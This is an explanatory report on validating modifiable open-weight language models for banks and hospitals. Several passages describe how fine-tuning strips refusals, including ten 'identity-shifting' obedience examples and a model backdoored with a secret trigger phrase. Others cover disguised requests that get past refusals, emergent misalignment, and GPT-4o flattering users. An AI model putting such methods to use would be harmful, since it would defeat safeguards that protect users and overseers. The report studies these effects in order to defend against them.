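# Validating Open-Weight AI Models That Deployers Can Modify, in Finance and Healthcare

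## What does it mean to validate a model that others can alter?

Model validation is an independent check that a model performs as expected for a stated use, together with a record of its limits. Banks have long validated the statistical models they use to grant credit and measure risk, and medical device makers must show that their software is fit for purpose. Both industries now also use large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A bank or hospital may therefore deploy a model that behaves differently from the one its developer tested, and the developer's test results may no longer apply.

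### Weights and the ways of changing them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers that determine how text becomes scores, and a 70-billion-parameter model has about 70 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the outputs. They store whatever the model has learned, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

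If a company keeps its model's weights private, customers can use the model only through the company's servers, either in an app or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Publishing the weights lets people download the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4 gets the weights without a full record of how they were produced.

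Anyone with the weights can train the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less computing because it leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 (the shorter dimension of B and A) holds about 262,000. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 8-billion-parameter models to medicine this way in under nine hours each, on a single graphics card.

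Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest of a few levels. A 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from about 140 gigabytes to about 35 and runs on much cheaper hardware. The rounding changes nearly all the weights, and nobody chooses which of the model's behaviours it affects.

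The wrapper is everything around the weights, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), retrieval (a document search whose results are added to the model's input), filters on inputs and outputs, and any tools the model can use. A new wrapper can change every answer without changing the weights. The wrapper is also easy to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user with access to the model can trivially disable external filters.

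One exact combination of base weights, adapter, quantization and wrapper is a configuration. Users only ever meet a configuration, never "the model" in general.

### A hypothetical chain

Suppose a developer releases a 70-billion-parameter model after testing its safety. A vendor fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of example conversations, less than one hundred-thousandth of the trillions of tokens used in the original training. The vendor sells the result to a bank and a hospital. Each quantizes its copy to 4 bits, adds retrieval from its own documents and writes a system prompt. Some months later, each rewrites the prompt, perhaps because the replies were too long.

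The bank's copy answers customers in financial difficulty, and the hospital's copy drafts replies to patients' messages. This report calls the developer the upstream developer, the vendor a modifier, and the bank and the hospital deployers who are also modifiers. Each copy has passed through six configurations, from the released model to the rewritten prompt. The developer tested the first, and users have interacted with the last two.

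Safety behaviour, meaning how the model responds when a wrong response could cause harm, matters most in both places. A customer who asks about missed mortgage payments may add that there is no point in going on. The model should point the customer to urgent help and bring in a member of staff, as well as giving repayment options. A patient asking for a repeat prescription may mention chest pain in passing, and a draft that deals only with the prescription is dangerous even if it is accurate about the drug.

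### What a validation result covers

In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, the US banking agencies describe validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits lie. Validation generally happens before first use. The validator examines the design and the evidence behind it, compares outputs with actual outcomes, and reviews the results of ongoing monitoring. The guidance excludes generative AI, so for a language model it provides a concept more than a rule. That concept ties validation to the model's purpose. Under the guidance, a sound model can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it, and extending a model beyond its original use calls for further analysis.

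A little notation makes the dependence plain. Let c be a configuration and u a use. The validator wants to estimate

R(c, u) = E[ h(x, y) ],

where x is a message of the kind people send in use u, y is the response that configuration c produces, h equals 1 if that response would be harmful in that use and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over messages and responses. The result is a rate of harm. Fine-tuning, quantizing or rewriting the prompt changes c, and with it the responses. Moving from the bank to the hospital changes both the messages and what counts as harm. A low value of R for one pair is evidence about that pair, and somebody has to show that it carries over to another.

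Even retraining with the same recipe can produce a model that behaves differently. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model several times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. So when a vendor retrains a model from an approved recipe, the new weights have not been validated.

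A strict standard would treat every edited model as a new one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses such a standard, under which two services are equivalent only if they give the same distribution of responses to every possible prompt. No bank could repeat its whole validation each time someone corrected the punctuation in a prompt, and most small edits probably do little harm. Institutions therefore need change control, meaning rules on which changes people may make, who approves them and what testing they need first. Revalidation means repeating all or part of the validation after a change or a set period.

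Someone also has to start these steps. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply its *Guideline E-23* from May 2027. Under the guideline, the model owner is the person or unit that coordinates a model's development, deployment, monitoring and documentation. A separate reviewer examines the model, and an approver decides whether the institution may use it. These roles are all within one institution, but in the hypothetical chain, the developer and the vendor shaped most of the model that the bank's model owner is now responsible for.

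### Task performance and safety behaviour

An institution that has modified a model will naturally check that it still does its job, but that check can miss a large change in safety. Shi and colleagues showed how large by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on different mixtures of two datasets. One contained real, unscreened exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. The other was a safety-oriented set, much of which clinicians had reviewed. Every version started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps.

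They then scored each version on two benchmarks. HealthBench measures the quality of medical answers against criteria that physicians wrote. PatientSafetyBench contains questions where a bad answer could hurt a patient, and a second language model judges whether each response is safe.

| Share of training drawn from safety-oriented data | Medical ability (%) | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.94 | 37.98 |
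| Half | 21.28 | 55.58 |
| All | 19.80 | 74.68 |

The models in the top and bottom rows have almost identical medical ability, but one answers safely about twice as often as the other. A validator who chose the model with the best medical score would pick the middle row and give up 19 percentage points of safety. A Qwen model of similar size showed a smaller gap, with safe rates of 69.74% and 86.27% at nearly equal medical ability. The safety judge agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample of responses, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points.

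*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares models that take speech as input before and after fine-tuning on harmless question-and-answer data. After fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio's accuracy on a general reasoning test fell by 5.30 points, while the success rate of harmful requests rose by 53.46 points. The much smaller change in reasoning accuracy suggests that the model had not simply become worse at everything.

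Modification does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that the medical model had fewer violations in seven of the pairs, with no significant difference overall. Google's MedGemma did worse than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion. A validator therefore cannot assume that modification will make a model more or less safe, and has to measure safety behaviour separately from task performance.

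### In-house, closed and open-weight models

How hard a model is to validate depends on who can change which parts of it. A bank that builds its own credit model controls every part. Only the vendor can change the weights of a closed vendor model, while anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change its weights.

| | Model built in-house | Closed vendor model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
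| Who can change the weights | The institution | The vendor; some vendors sell fine-tuning on their own servers | Anyone who holds a copy |
| Who can change the wrapper | The institution | The vendor for its own filters; the deployer for its prompt and documents | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Whether the deployer can keep a fixed copy | Yes | No; it relies on the vendor's version label | Yes, if it runs the weights itself |
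| What a validator can examine | Data, code, weights and outputs | Outputs, and the documents the vendor supplies | Weights and outputs, but seldom the training data |
| How a repair reaches users | The institution installs it | The vendor installs it for everyone | Each holder decides whether to install it |

Closed models can change without notice, a weakness that open weights can cure. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe how vendors alter hosted models and the systems that serve them without changing the version that customers see. They cite Anthropic's report on three faults that degraded its Claude Sonnet 4 model in 2025 without any change to the interface. One of these, a routing error, affected up to 16% of requests. In their own small trial, database code from the same model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. They suspect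 an unannounced change, but identical prompts also gave varying results in their repeated runs, so a single failure is weak evidence of one.

When a hospital stores the weights on its own machines, the vendor cannot change the model without the hospital knowing. The hospital can take a digital fingerprint of the file it validated and confirm at any time that the same file is in use, and patients' messages need not leave the building. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims against the model's actual behaviour and do research into its internal workings that requires direct access to the parameters. Because the original model remains available, a validator can test a modification by putting the same questions to the model before and after the change.

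Only deployers who hold the weights have these advantages. Many instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which puts them in the same position as a closed vendor's customer. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 hosted services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Most of the companies they tracked host open-weight models, so the figures are not evidence that such models change more often than closed ones. The researchers also could not distinguish changes to the weights from changes to hardware or software. Two of the hosts they asked declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

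A fixed copy can also give different answers to the same request, because the software normally picks each token at random according to its probability. The probabilities themselves can shift slightly between identical requests, depending on the chip and on which other requests the machine is processing. A validator therefore has to run the same test several times and report a rate, and should record the serving software along with the weights.

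Compared with closed models, the greatest disadvantage of open-weight models is that they are harder to repair after release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI could not undo. In the hypothetical chain, the developer may not know that the bank exists. If the developer discovers a flaw and publishes corrected weights, nothing changes for the bank's customers until the vendor has repeated its fine-tuning on the new version and the bank has quantized, wrapped and tested the result.

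## How does fine-tuning change a model's safety behaviour?

In the hypothetical chain, the vendor fine-tuned the developer's model before the bank or the hospital received it. Near the end of training, in a stage called alignment, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning then continues the training on data the developer has never seen. This often makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. The effect varies widely, however, and some fine-tuned models are safer than the originals.

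### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. They tested both with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

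The experiments used three kinds of training data. The first paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The second, called identity-shifting data, had only ten examples and no harmful content, but taught the model to adopt a persona that puts obedience first. The third was benign data from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
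|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. Screening the training data would not have caught everything, because neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of the identity-shifting examples.

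The benign rows matter most for a bank or hospital, which doesn't want to remove a model's refusals. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset with Meta's recommended settings, Llama complied fully with about one harmful request in six. Higher learning rates (larger changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety further. In every benign experiment, the categories that weakened most included fraud, economic harm, malware and political campaigning. A bank that looked only at the average across all categories could miss the weakening in those closest to its business.

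Qi and colleagues also showed that a dishonest modifier could hide the change. They trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase accompanied them. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the phrase and 63.3% with it.

These experiments measured refusals, which are only part of safety behaviour. The hospital's patients will rarely ask for anything harmful, and a model that refuses every malicious request may still overlook a mention of chest pain. Most later studies have the same limitation.

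### What later work has confirmed and revised

Later studies, including those on Llama and speech models described earlier, have repeatedly found that harmless data can weaken refusals and that the amount of data is a poor guide to the damage. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) aligned a Llama 2 model themselves. After alignment, it had a harmfulness score of 3.3%. Fine-tuning on 52,000 Alpaca examples raised the score to 32.3%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca questions that ask for a list raised it to 69.7%, slightly higher than the 64.0% from 100 examples written to be harmful. A small, uniform set of harmless examples can therefore do more damage than a large, varied one, which is a concern for a vendor whose training conversations all follow one template.

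Fine-tuning on harmless questions that an aligned model tends to refuse may also weaken its safety behaviour. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) pairs such questions with ordinary, harmless answers and investigates when the model's new willingness to answer extends to harmful requests. Medical data may well contain such questions, since a nurse can have good reason to ask what dose of a drug is lethal.

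Studies of published models show more mixed results than the laboratory experiments. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public variants of four open-weight models with the aligned originals on 15 benchmarks. On a 100-point safety scale, the average score fell by 4.9 points for variants of Llama-3.2-1B and by 2.3 points for variants of Qwen3.5-27B. It rose slightly for variants of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama-3.2-1B group included the raw model from before alignment, and without it the group's average loss is about 3.1 points. Individual fine-tunes in that group ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2.

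Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, so these averages do not estimate the effect of a typical fine-tune. They also measured how often models accepted harmless requests that might look suspicious. The Qwen3-1.7B variants scored 20.1 points lower than the original on this measure, while their safety score barely changed. A fine-tuned hospital assistant could likewise start refusing legitimate questions about overdoses or self-harm.

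### Medical models and their bases

Comparing a medical model with the general-purpose model it came from is the most direct way to see what specialisation did. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto made the 14 comparisons mentioned earlier and found no significant overall difference. Their test simulates a hospital room in which a language model controls a robot. The model receives 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. It can refuse or reply with a plan of action for the robot. A response counts as a violation if GPT-5.4 judges that it breaches at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

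On average, the medical model's violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower than its counterpart's, but the direction differed between families.

| Medical model | General-purpose base | Violation rate compared with the base |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Lower |
| Meditron3 | Llama 3.1 | Higher |
| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 | Higher |
| Aloe | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | Higher |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 | Higher |
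| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 | Lower |

All these rates were high. The 17 Llama-family models averaged 80.7%, and none was below 60%. MedGemma 4B, an Aloe model built on Qwen, and both models in the Med42 medical family each violated the principles in more than 80% of cases. When a base model already complies with most harmful instructions, fine-tuning has little refusal behaviour left to remove. This may partly explain why the average loss seen in other experiments did not appear here.

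Nakao and Takemoto did not test why the families differed. They suggest that training on clinical questions and answers rewards a model for following instructions, which could explain the increases in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. They interpret UltraMedical's improvement as a sign that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety if developers design for it. UltraMedical's developers set out to build "specialized generalists", so their training may have kept more of the general model's behaviour, but this is a guess. The experiment by Shi and colleagues described earlier is firmer evidence that training data matters, because changing only the data nearly doubled the share of safe responses.

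Across the whole study, larger open-weight models had lower violation rates, even after the researchers allowed for release date. MedGemma's results are consistent with larger models withstanding fine-tuning better, but one pair at each size is too little evidence for a general rule. The two MedGemma models also differ in more than size, since the 4B version reads images as well as text, while the 27B version in the test handles only text.

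A model's safety results can also depend on the test. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, found weakened safety in models specialised for code and mathematics, but the medical model they tested, MedGemma-1.5-4B, remained well aligned. An earlier version of that model did badly when it controlled the simulated robot, so a hospital that read only one of the two studies would get a misleading impression of the model family.

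### Financial models

The evidence on finance is thinner, and much of it compares models with different origins. *FinSafetyBench* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses court judgments and professional ethics exams as the basis for requests for help with misconduct such as money laundering and insider trading. Five general-purpose models almost never complied with plain requests, while XuanYuan-13B, a Chinese financial model, complied more often. When the requests were disguised to get around refusals, however, XuanYuan complied less often than several of the general models. Its average compliance rate on disguised English-language requests about financial crime was 57.5%, compared with 93.6% for Mistral-Small-24B.

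Financial training may not have caused XuanYuan's weaker result on plain requests, because Hou and colleagues did not test the model XuanYuan was built from. They also kept only requests that Qwen2.5-32B had consistently refused, which guaranteed that this general-purpose model would do well. *TRIDENT* (2025), a benchmark for finance, medicine and law, has a similar finding and weakness. Several specialised models, particularly in law and finance, had the lowest safety performance, but a finance model called AdaptLLM did comparatively well.

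Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested two public fine-tunes of the same Google model, Gemma-2-9b-it. The medical version complied with 1% of plain harmful requests on general subjects, and the financial version complied with 21%. Because both started as the same model, the gap must come from their fine-tuning. On 142 harmful requests about finance, the financial version complied 71.8% of the time. A financial version of Llama 2 complied with only 8.5% of the same requests, so training on financial text does not always produce a high rate. The researchers did not report rates for the original models, so the size of each change is unknown.

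*FinGuard* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned to detect breaches of financial regulation. On eight general safety benchmarks, fine-tuning raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 79.2 to 81.0 for users' questions and from 79.6 to 82.4 for models' answers. This result may not carry over to the bank's assistant, because FinGuard only classifies conversations, and learning to spot misconduct is closer to safety training than learning to answer customers is.

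### Training on bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers about others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked them open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. Up to 40% of the answers expressed harmful aims or values, although nearly all of the answers were coherent.

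Every example in those datasets was deliberately bad, so the figure does not predict the effect of a few mistakes in a large dataset. The experiment suggests that a hospital should not limit its tests of a model to the subject of the model's training data. If a vendor has trained the model on poor advice about medicines, it may also give bad answers on unrelated subjects.

### Why refusals weaken

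Fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety behaviour by changing how its responses begin. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a response that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, while one that opens by agreeing will probably go on to help. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), a later paper by Qi and others, argues that alignment mainly affects the first few tokens, as Gan and colleagues note in their review of the field. In a customer service dataset, nearly every answer opens by helping. Training on it makes such openings more likely in general, and once a response to a harmful request has started that way, the model's alignment does little to stop it. This would explain why harmless data can weaken safety, and why ten examples of obedience did so much damage.

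Measurements inside a model show a related change. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Harmful and harmless requests produce different activations, and the average difference between them gives a "refusal direction". Strengthening the activations along this direction makes a refusal more likely. Chhabra and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a medical fine-tune of it and found that harmful and harmless requests had become harder to tell apart. At the layer they studied, the signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker. The fine-tuned model still had its mechanism for refusing, but earlier layers passed on less of the information that the later layer needed, which caused almost all of the weakening.

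Hsiung and colleagues suspected that refusals are fragile when the examples used in the original alignment resemble the later fine-tuning data. To test this, they aligned copies of Llama 2 with 5,000 safety examples that were either similar to the fine-tuning data, dissimilar to it or randomly chosen. They judged similarity by comparing the activations the examples produced. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmfulness score was 44.7% for the similar set, 41.3% for the random set and 39.7% for the dissimilar set. Fine-tuning on summaries of chat conversations gave the same order, with smaller gaps.

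The effect is modest and does not always hold. With only 1,000 safety examples, the random set did worse than the similar one after fine-tuning on Alpaca. When the fine-tuning data were openly harmful, the dissimilar set gave no consistent benefit. The amount of safety data mattered more. Using the full set of about 7,700 examples lowered the score after Alpaca to 32.3%. A bank could make little use of the finding anyway, because developers seldom publish their alignment data.

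Another explanation is that learning the new task and staying safe require conflicting changes to the weights. Training uses a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the error. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient for the user's task with the gradient for a set of safety examples, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The similarity was −0.16 when all the training data was harmful, −0.05 when a quarter of it was, and 0.02, meaning no conflict, when the data was benign.

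Conflicting gradients can therefore help explain the effect of harmful examples, but not why fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens refusals. For a vendor with clean data, the explanation based on opening words fits better. A model can gradually become less likely to refuse simply because nothing in the new data reinforces refusal, even if no single training step works against safety.

### Preserving safety during training

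Developers have tried to build protections into open weights that survive later fine-tuning, but these have so far proved fragile. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) confirm this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. A model's safety after fine-tuning therefore depends a great deal on whether the people who modify it try to keep it safe.

The simplest way to limit the loss of safety behaviour is to mix safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training data. This takes little effort, but how much it helps depends on the task. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Adding 1,000 did no better. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, including 3% safety examples in benign datasets lowered the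 harmfulness score from 32.3% to 21.7% for Alpaca and from 29.7% to 2.7% for chat summaries, with almost no effect on the quality of the summaries.

SafeGrad goes further by changing the training steps themselves. It needs a small set of trusted safety examples and a frozen copy of the original model. Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of the user's data and compute the task gradient, g_task.
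2. Take a batch of safety examples and compute the safety gradient, g_safe. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original model's.
3. Multiply the two gradients number by number and add up the results, which gives their dot product. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and SafeGrad replaces g_task with g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe. This removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety and leaves the rest.
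4. Add the safety gradient, multiplied by a chosen weight, and update the model with the sum.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a task gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 2). Their dot product is −2, and the negative sign means they conflict. The formula changes the task gradient to (3, 0), which keeps the task's change to the first weight and removes the change to the second that would have undone safety. Adding the safety gradient with a coefficient of 1 gives (3, 2).

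Yi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples to judge whether a text was positive or negative, after replacing some of them with harmful examples. The safety set had 100 examples. A separate model checked responses to 1,000 harmful requests, and the table gives the share it flagged as unsafe.

| Share of harmful training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
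|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

Average task accuracy was 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 93.7% with SafeGrad's protection. When only 5% of the training data was harmful, mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad. SafeGrad works better when much of the training data is harmful, which is a greater concern for a company that fine-tunes models on strangers' data than for a hospital that has screened its own.

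With clean data, the two gradients rarely conflict, so step 3 would seldom change anything. The safety gradient would still pull the model towards its original behaviour, and that alone may help. But this comparison always included some harmful data and used a very simple task, so it is weak evidence about a medical assistant trained on long conversations.

### Repairing a model afterwards

Only the organisation doing the training can use SafeGrad. If the vendor took no such precautions, the bank and the hospital need a repair that works on finished weights, such as Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter. It requires no further training, but it does need the original aligned model that was fine-tuned.

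The procedure starts by running harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and recording the activations at the end of each prompt. In every layer, the average for harmless prompts is subtracted from the average for harmful ones and the result is scaled to length 1. This gives a safety direction v for that layer, closely related to the refusal direction described above. Two weight matrices in each layer then receive a small addition:

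ΔW = λ v (vᵀW).

For an input x, the output of such a matrix changes from Wx to Wx + λ v (vᵀWx). This multiplies the part of the output that lies along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. Han and Takahashi set λ to 0.2 for the small models, which strengthens the safety signal by a fifth, and to 0.4 for the larger ones. They store the additions as an adapter, which a deployer can load onto any fine-tune of the same original model and remove if it causes problems. Computing the directions for the small models took a minute or two on one graphics card.

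The table gives average scores out of 100, where higher is always better. The column for harmless requests shows how readily the models accepted them.

| Original model | Safety: original | Safety: fine-tuned | Safety: patched | Harmless requests: fine-tuned → patched | Knowledge and reasoning: fine-tuned → patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
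| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

In all four groups, the patched models were safer on average than the aligned originals. Their main drawback was that they refused more harmless requests, especially at the larger sizes. This partly depends on which harmless prompts are used to compute the direction. For one Qwen model, switching to everyday instructions turned a loss of 4.2 points on harmless requests into a gain of 4.5, but shrank the safety gain from 4.6 points to 1.6. A deployer can adjust this balance, but has to decide how many unnecessary refusals to accept for a given gain in safety.

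The size of the gains is uncertain. Han and Takahashi computed the directions from one part of each benchmark and tested on the rest, so the patch may do less well on requests of a different kind. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote, and scoring the same responses with a single judge could turn a safety gain into a loss. Three of the Llama-3.2-1B variants had lower overall scores after the patch. The researchers did not test the patched models against people trying to defeat them.

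Chhabra and colleagues tried a related repair, called SPECTRA, on medical, legal and financial models. It also strengthens the original model's refusal direction, but mainly for inputs that resemble harmful requests. After the repair, the financial Gemma model answered 7.0% of harmful financial requests, down from 71.8%. Its score fell from 68.0% to 66.7% on a financial knowledge test and by five points on one general reading test, and its refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points. The financial Llama model answered only 8.5% of harmful requests before the repair and 7.0% after it.

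These are large benefits with a small drawback, but the researchers had to choose the strength of the repair separately for each model. A bank could not assume that settings that worked on one fine-tuned model would suit its own. The repair also changes the weights again, so the bank would have to test the repaired model as a new configuration, including on harmless customer requests.

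## What do quantization and wrapping do to safety behaviour?

In the hypothetical chain, the bank and the hospital each quantized the vendor's model to 4 bits, then wrapped it with document retrieval and a system prompt. Neither trained the model, but quantization and wrapping can each change safety behaviour. Quantizing to 8 bits usually has little effect. At 4 bits the effect depends on the model and the method, and some 4-bit copies are more cautious than the original. In one medical test, changing the system prompt halved the rate of unsafe answers or raised it by about 70%, depending on the instructions.

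### How rounding changes the weights

Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes should shrink a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35. The actual size is slightly larger because the software must also record which numbers the 16 available values stand for. In the main format tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), every 64 weights share a scale and an offset, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight, or about 39 gigabytes for the whole model.

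Suppose the smallest weight in such a group is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45. With 4 bits there are 16 evenly spaced values with 15 gaps between them, so the step is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. With 8 bits there are 256 values and the step is about 0.003. The software rounds each weight to the nearest value.

| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Stored at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 0.10 | 0.1206 |
| 0.013 | 0.00 | 0.0118 |
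| −0.180 | −0.20 | −0.1794 |

One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 1.20, the 4-bit step would double to 0.10. Small groups limit this effect but require storing more scales.

Rounding each weight to the nearest value does not always give the most accurate output, because a layer multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the results. Many methods therefore run sample text, called calibration data, through the original model to see what the inputs usually are. Suppose the inputs to the first and third weights in the table are usually 2 and 1. The original weights give 2 × 0.12 − 0.18 = 0.06, while the rounded ones give 2 × 0.10 − 0.20 = 0. Storing the third weight as −0.15 instead gives 0.05, which is much closer, although −0.15 is further from the original weight. GPTQ, a widely used method, adjusts later weights to make up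 for the rounding of earlier ones. Another, AWQ, identifies weights that multiply large inputs and rescales them before rounding, so that they lose less precision.

Calibrating a quantized model on medical text can lower its accuracy on medical questions, though a hospital might expect such text to work best for a medical assistant. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) calibrated a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on questions from a medical exam instead of Wikipedia text. The model's accuracy on that exam fell from 53.1% to 26.9%, barely better than guessing among four options. They did not measure safety in this experiment.

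Calibration is also designed only to reproduce the original model's outputs on the sample text. If that text contains no harmful requests or emergencies, calibration does not check how the model handles them. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that a quantized model can still predict ordinary text well after losing much of its safety behaviour.

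### Safety before and after quantization

Most results show little loss of safety at 8 bits. Twagirayezu and Mitra compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them medical, before and after quantizing them with GPTQ. They found so little change at 8 bits that they recommend it as a default. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Refusal rates moved by at most 2.6 percentage points with 8-bit GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests. Only one model changed significantly at 8 bits, and it refused more often.

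In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with a sampling setting that makes replies more varied. The model complied with 29.8% of harmful requests at full precision, 35.5% after 8-bit AWQ quantization and 37.1% after 4-bit AWQ. Using 8 bits is a sensible starting point for a deployer, but the quantized model still needs a safety test.

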